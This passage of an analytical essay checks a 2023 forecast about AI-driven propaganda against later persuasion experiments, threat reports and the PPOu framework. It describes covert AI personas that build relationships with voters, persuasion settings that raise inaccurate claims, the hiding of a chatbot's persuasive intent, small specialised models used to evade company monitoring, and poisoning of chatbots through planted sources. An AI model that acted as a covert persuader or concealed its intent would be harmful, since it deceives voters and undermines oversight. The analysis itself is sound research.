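The closest well-documented case is the commercial persona service that Anthropic reported in April 2025, whose personas went beyond automated posting by building relationships. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, write that political campaigns and covert operations now "reportedly" use AI for two-way conversations with voters and others. This is weaker evidence, and some of the campaigns may be open about what they are doing.

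Other cases resemble agent-run networks, but the evidence doesn't show that agents ran them. The data-centre team asked ChatGPT for comments and posted them from X accounts. The International Burke Institute's fake analysts had AI-generated faces and videos, but neither OpenAI nor Meta describes an agent running them. GoLaxy's planned system comes closer, but Ohlberg thought that fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing. Mako warns that operators are moving to agents, and GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario includes agents that talk to voters, but both are arguments about what could happen.

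The small number of known cases is weak evidence that such networks are rare. Anthropic could describe its case because the service ran on Anthropic's own model, but operators who download a model and run it themselves leave its developer no record of their use.

The forecast gave much less space to the possibility that propagandists might manipulate other people's chatbots, a new tactic that is now easier to document. Goldstein and colleagues mentioned research on "poisoning" language models with planted text. Several major chatbots have since repeated false claims from the Pravda network's websites. Data voids explain most of those errors better than poisoned training does, so the forecast correctly identified chatbots as a target but may have been wrong about how propagandists would influence them.

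### What the persuasion experiments found

Researchers have tested the prediction about persuasive messages more thoroughly than the others. In the usual design, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something else or not at all. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points is therefore a difference in average agreement, and doesn't mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides, let alone their vote.

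*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was the largest of these studies, with 19 models and 707 British political issues. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues at Yale, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign-style videos. It measured the share of people who supported a policy, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

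| Study | People | Comparison | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | For GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | A non-political chat, and human persuaders | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points for AI, 0.4 for humans after 5 to 10 months |
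| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 | An unrelated video, and a persuasive video | About 13 percentage points for both chatbot and persuasive video | About 5 percentage points for both after five weeks |

The human persuaders in the 2026 study included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. This is a harder test than the forecast required, since Goldstein and colleagues had in mind propagandists who barely knew their target's language.

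The AI seems to have won because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

A covert agent posing as a local pensioner would arouse suspicion if it sent 300 words of statistics within a second. If it slows down, participants find it more human, but it loses its advantage over a skilled person. It would still be about as persuasive as an elite debater, and an operator could run thousands of copies.

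Word counts may also explain why Chen and colleagues found chatbots no more persuasive than videos. Their chatbots wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, fewer than the AI that beat the debaters wrote in a single reply. The chatbots' instructions may be another reason. Chen and colleagues based them on training material for canvassers, but Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 that telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use canvassing techniques.

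### False claims, tailoring and specialised models

For information integrity, the accuracy of the models' claims matters as much as their persuasiveness. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent as accurate. Accuracy was lower in the more persuasive settings. When instructed to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which roughly 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate.

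The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Participants in the 2026 study were equally persuaded by true and false claims, and their suspicion that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. An operator therefore has little to gain or lose by lying, so accuracy is up to whoever builds or runs the model.

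The forecast did badly on personalized propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues thought that models might make propaganda more effective by tailoring it to each reader, although they called the benefit uncertain. In the 2025 study, using personal information about the participants added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These were brief encounters, however, and an agent that had interacted with someone for months might make better use of what it had learned.

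Hackenburg and colleagues also tested specialised models in their 2025 study. They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched that of a much larger commercial model from August 2024. The same method added less than a point to the effect of the leading commercial models. Specialisation therefore gives the most help to operators who can't or won't use the best models, including anyone who wants to avoid monitoring by an AI company.

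### Changing what people do

An election operation may be aimed less at changing people's opinions than at getting them to vote or stay at home. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on another website. Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a neutral chat.

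In the first experiment, the methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across the 15 versions of the conversation was only 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this is not strong evidence that the two are unrelated. A more useful finding for an election authority is that AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't support the cause, and got signatures mainly from those who already did. Opinion polls would therefore show little sign of an operation that mobilises one side's supporters.

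However, signing a petition takes a minute or two, while voting can take an hour. The study also didn't test attempts to talk people out of acting. The result makes it more plausible that AI could affect turnout, but doesn't show by how much.

### From a paid conversation to an election

All the participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most of them were paid. Chen and colleagues point out that a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it, and most research on AI persuasion skips the first step. If an operation reaches $N$ people, a share $r$ of them start a conversation and a share $e$ of those change their minds, it persuades

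$$N \times r \times e$$

people. A paid experiment measures $e$ under conditions where $r$ is close to 1.

Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms to find out what happens outside a survey. They offered people a dollar to talk to it, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an operation that reached 200,000 voters would have about 1,770 conversations. If 5 per cent of those conversations changed a voter's mind permanently, the operation would persuade 88 voters. Applying the 5 per cent to all 200,000 voters would instead give 10,000.

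A friendly message from a supposed neighbour might get far more replies than an advertisement, but no good public figure exists for the reply rate. The known operations give little reason to assume a high one, since most of the accounts in OpenAI's June 2026 report attracted almost no engagement.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary video advertising, but their assumptions favour chatbots. The median expert they consulted thought that an advertisement's effect in real life would be about 14 per cent of its effect in a survey. The researchers instead used the lowest answer any expert gave, 1 per cent, for advertising and made no reduction for chatbots. At 14 per cent, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the same reduction would raise the highest chatbot figure from $74 to about $530. The researchers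 chose these assumptions to avoid underestimating the danger from AI, so their figures are more useful as a worst-case warning than as a forecast of what campaigns will pay.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, an AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Such a decline would greatly weaken an operation that talked to voters in spring about an autumn election, but it would have much less effect on one that waited until the last week. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect.

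Operators may benefit from hiding a chatbot's intent to persuade. In July 2026 researchers told some of 1,500 British participants what instructions their chatbot had, including that it should hide its persuasive goal. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who knew of the intent to persuade were less persuaded. But Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human. A label saying only "AI" may therefore do little to protect voters, and a covert operation wouldn't voluntarily reveal its purpose.

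The evidence only partly bears out the prediction of more persuasive messages. Models can write such messages, but no published case shows an operation that changed many minds because a model wrote its messages.

### Is propaganda harder to discover?

Investigators used to find many fake accounts by spotting identical posts. Goldstein and colleagues expected models to remove this clue by writing every post differently. They also thought models would spare operators from risky shortcuts such as plagiarism. Their example was a news site run by Russian military intelligence, whose invented journalists plagiarised one another until an editor at another publication noticed.

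This forecast seems to have overestimated propagandists. The International Burke Institute's operators had ChatGPT but still copied nearly all the articles that OpenAI checked. Using AI also leaves new clues, such as stray prompts and error messages, and when operators use a commercial model, the company that runs it can read their instructions.

Varied wording probably makes single posts harder to recognise. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* mentions a study in which 77 per cent of participants mistook text by ChatGPT for human writing. That figure should be compared with how often participants judged human writing to be human, because people who assume that nearly everything is human would score the same. Even a perfect imitation of human writing would not hide the payments, the login times or the fact that forty accounts appeared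 on the same day.

The prediction remains untestable because the evidence for it would be operations that nobody has found. Researchers could come closer to testing it by running harmless networks of test accounts with a platform's permission, some posting AI-written text and others posting copied text, and measuring how long the platform's investigators took to find each network.

### Why the evidence disagrees

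AI propaganda looks powerful in the experiments but weak in the threat reports. A framework by Goldstein and Sastry, who both worked on the 2023 forecast, helps explain the difference. *The PPOu Framework* (2024) divides the study of a malicious use into three stages: plausibility (whether a system can do the task at all), performance (how well it does the task compared with the alternatives), and observed use (whether anyone uses it this way in practice).

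Most of the 2023 forecast rested on plausibility, with some early evidence of performance. The Harvard student showed that a model could write convincing public comments. The persuasion experiments test performance, and OpenAI's reports document actual use. A model can pass the first two stages easily and still see little use, perhaps because operators can't find an audience or because their managers only count posts. The forecast of cheaper tactics held up best because evidence supports it at all three stages: models can write posts, the cost calculations favour them, and investigators keep finding operators who use them. There is strong evidence that agents can win voters over in conversation, but little evidence that operators use them to do so.

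Each stage has a different weakness. Testers may conclude that a model can't do something when they have only failed to find the right instructions. A performance test can't include the real attacker, since it would be unethical to give a Russian propaganda agency a new model and measure the results. Evidence of actual use covers only the cases that are detected, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that if the hidden cases differ from the known ones, collecting more known cases can make the overall picture less accurate. Past use is also a poor guide to how a better model will be used.

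Analysts also misjudge what attackers want. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. The forecast contained a similar but milder error. It focused on writing propaganda, but some operators turned out to value a model just as much for office work.

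The forecast still did fairly well by the standards of long-range forecasting. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, and most of the papers were right less than half the time. None of the seven predictions has clearly failed, though their cautious wording made failure unlikely. The check also has a weakness that nobody can fully remove, because OpenAI helped write the forecast and now supplies much of the evidence about real operations.

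The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, finds that evidence of AI's ability to produce manipulative content has grown since January 2025, while evidence of its effectiveness in real-world settings "remains limited". It also describes manipulation as hard to detect in practice and the evidence for every proposed remedy as mixed. The Irish Examiner summarises the report as finding limited evidence that malicious actors use AI to manipulate people, or that internet users share such content widely.

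Evidence about public posts is "limited" partly because investigators have measured the audiences of several operations and found them small. For private conversations, the reason is almost entirely that few researchers have been able to study them. The assessment came out in February 2026, before the comparison with expert debaters and before OpenAI's reports of that summer. These have strengthened the evidence of performance and added a few more operations with small audiences, so the experts' judgement still seems right in December.

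They also write that AI content could become more persuasive, for example if people come to depend more on AI. That would matter most for chatbots that people already consult every day, because the user starts the conversation and the operator doesn't have to find an audience. To use this route, a foreign agency would have to influence the sources a chatbot retrieves or its training data, as the Pravda network has tried to do.
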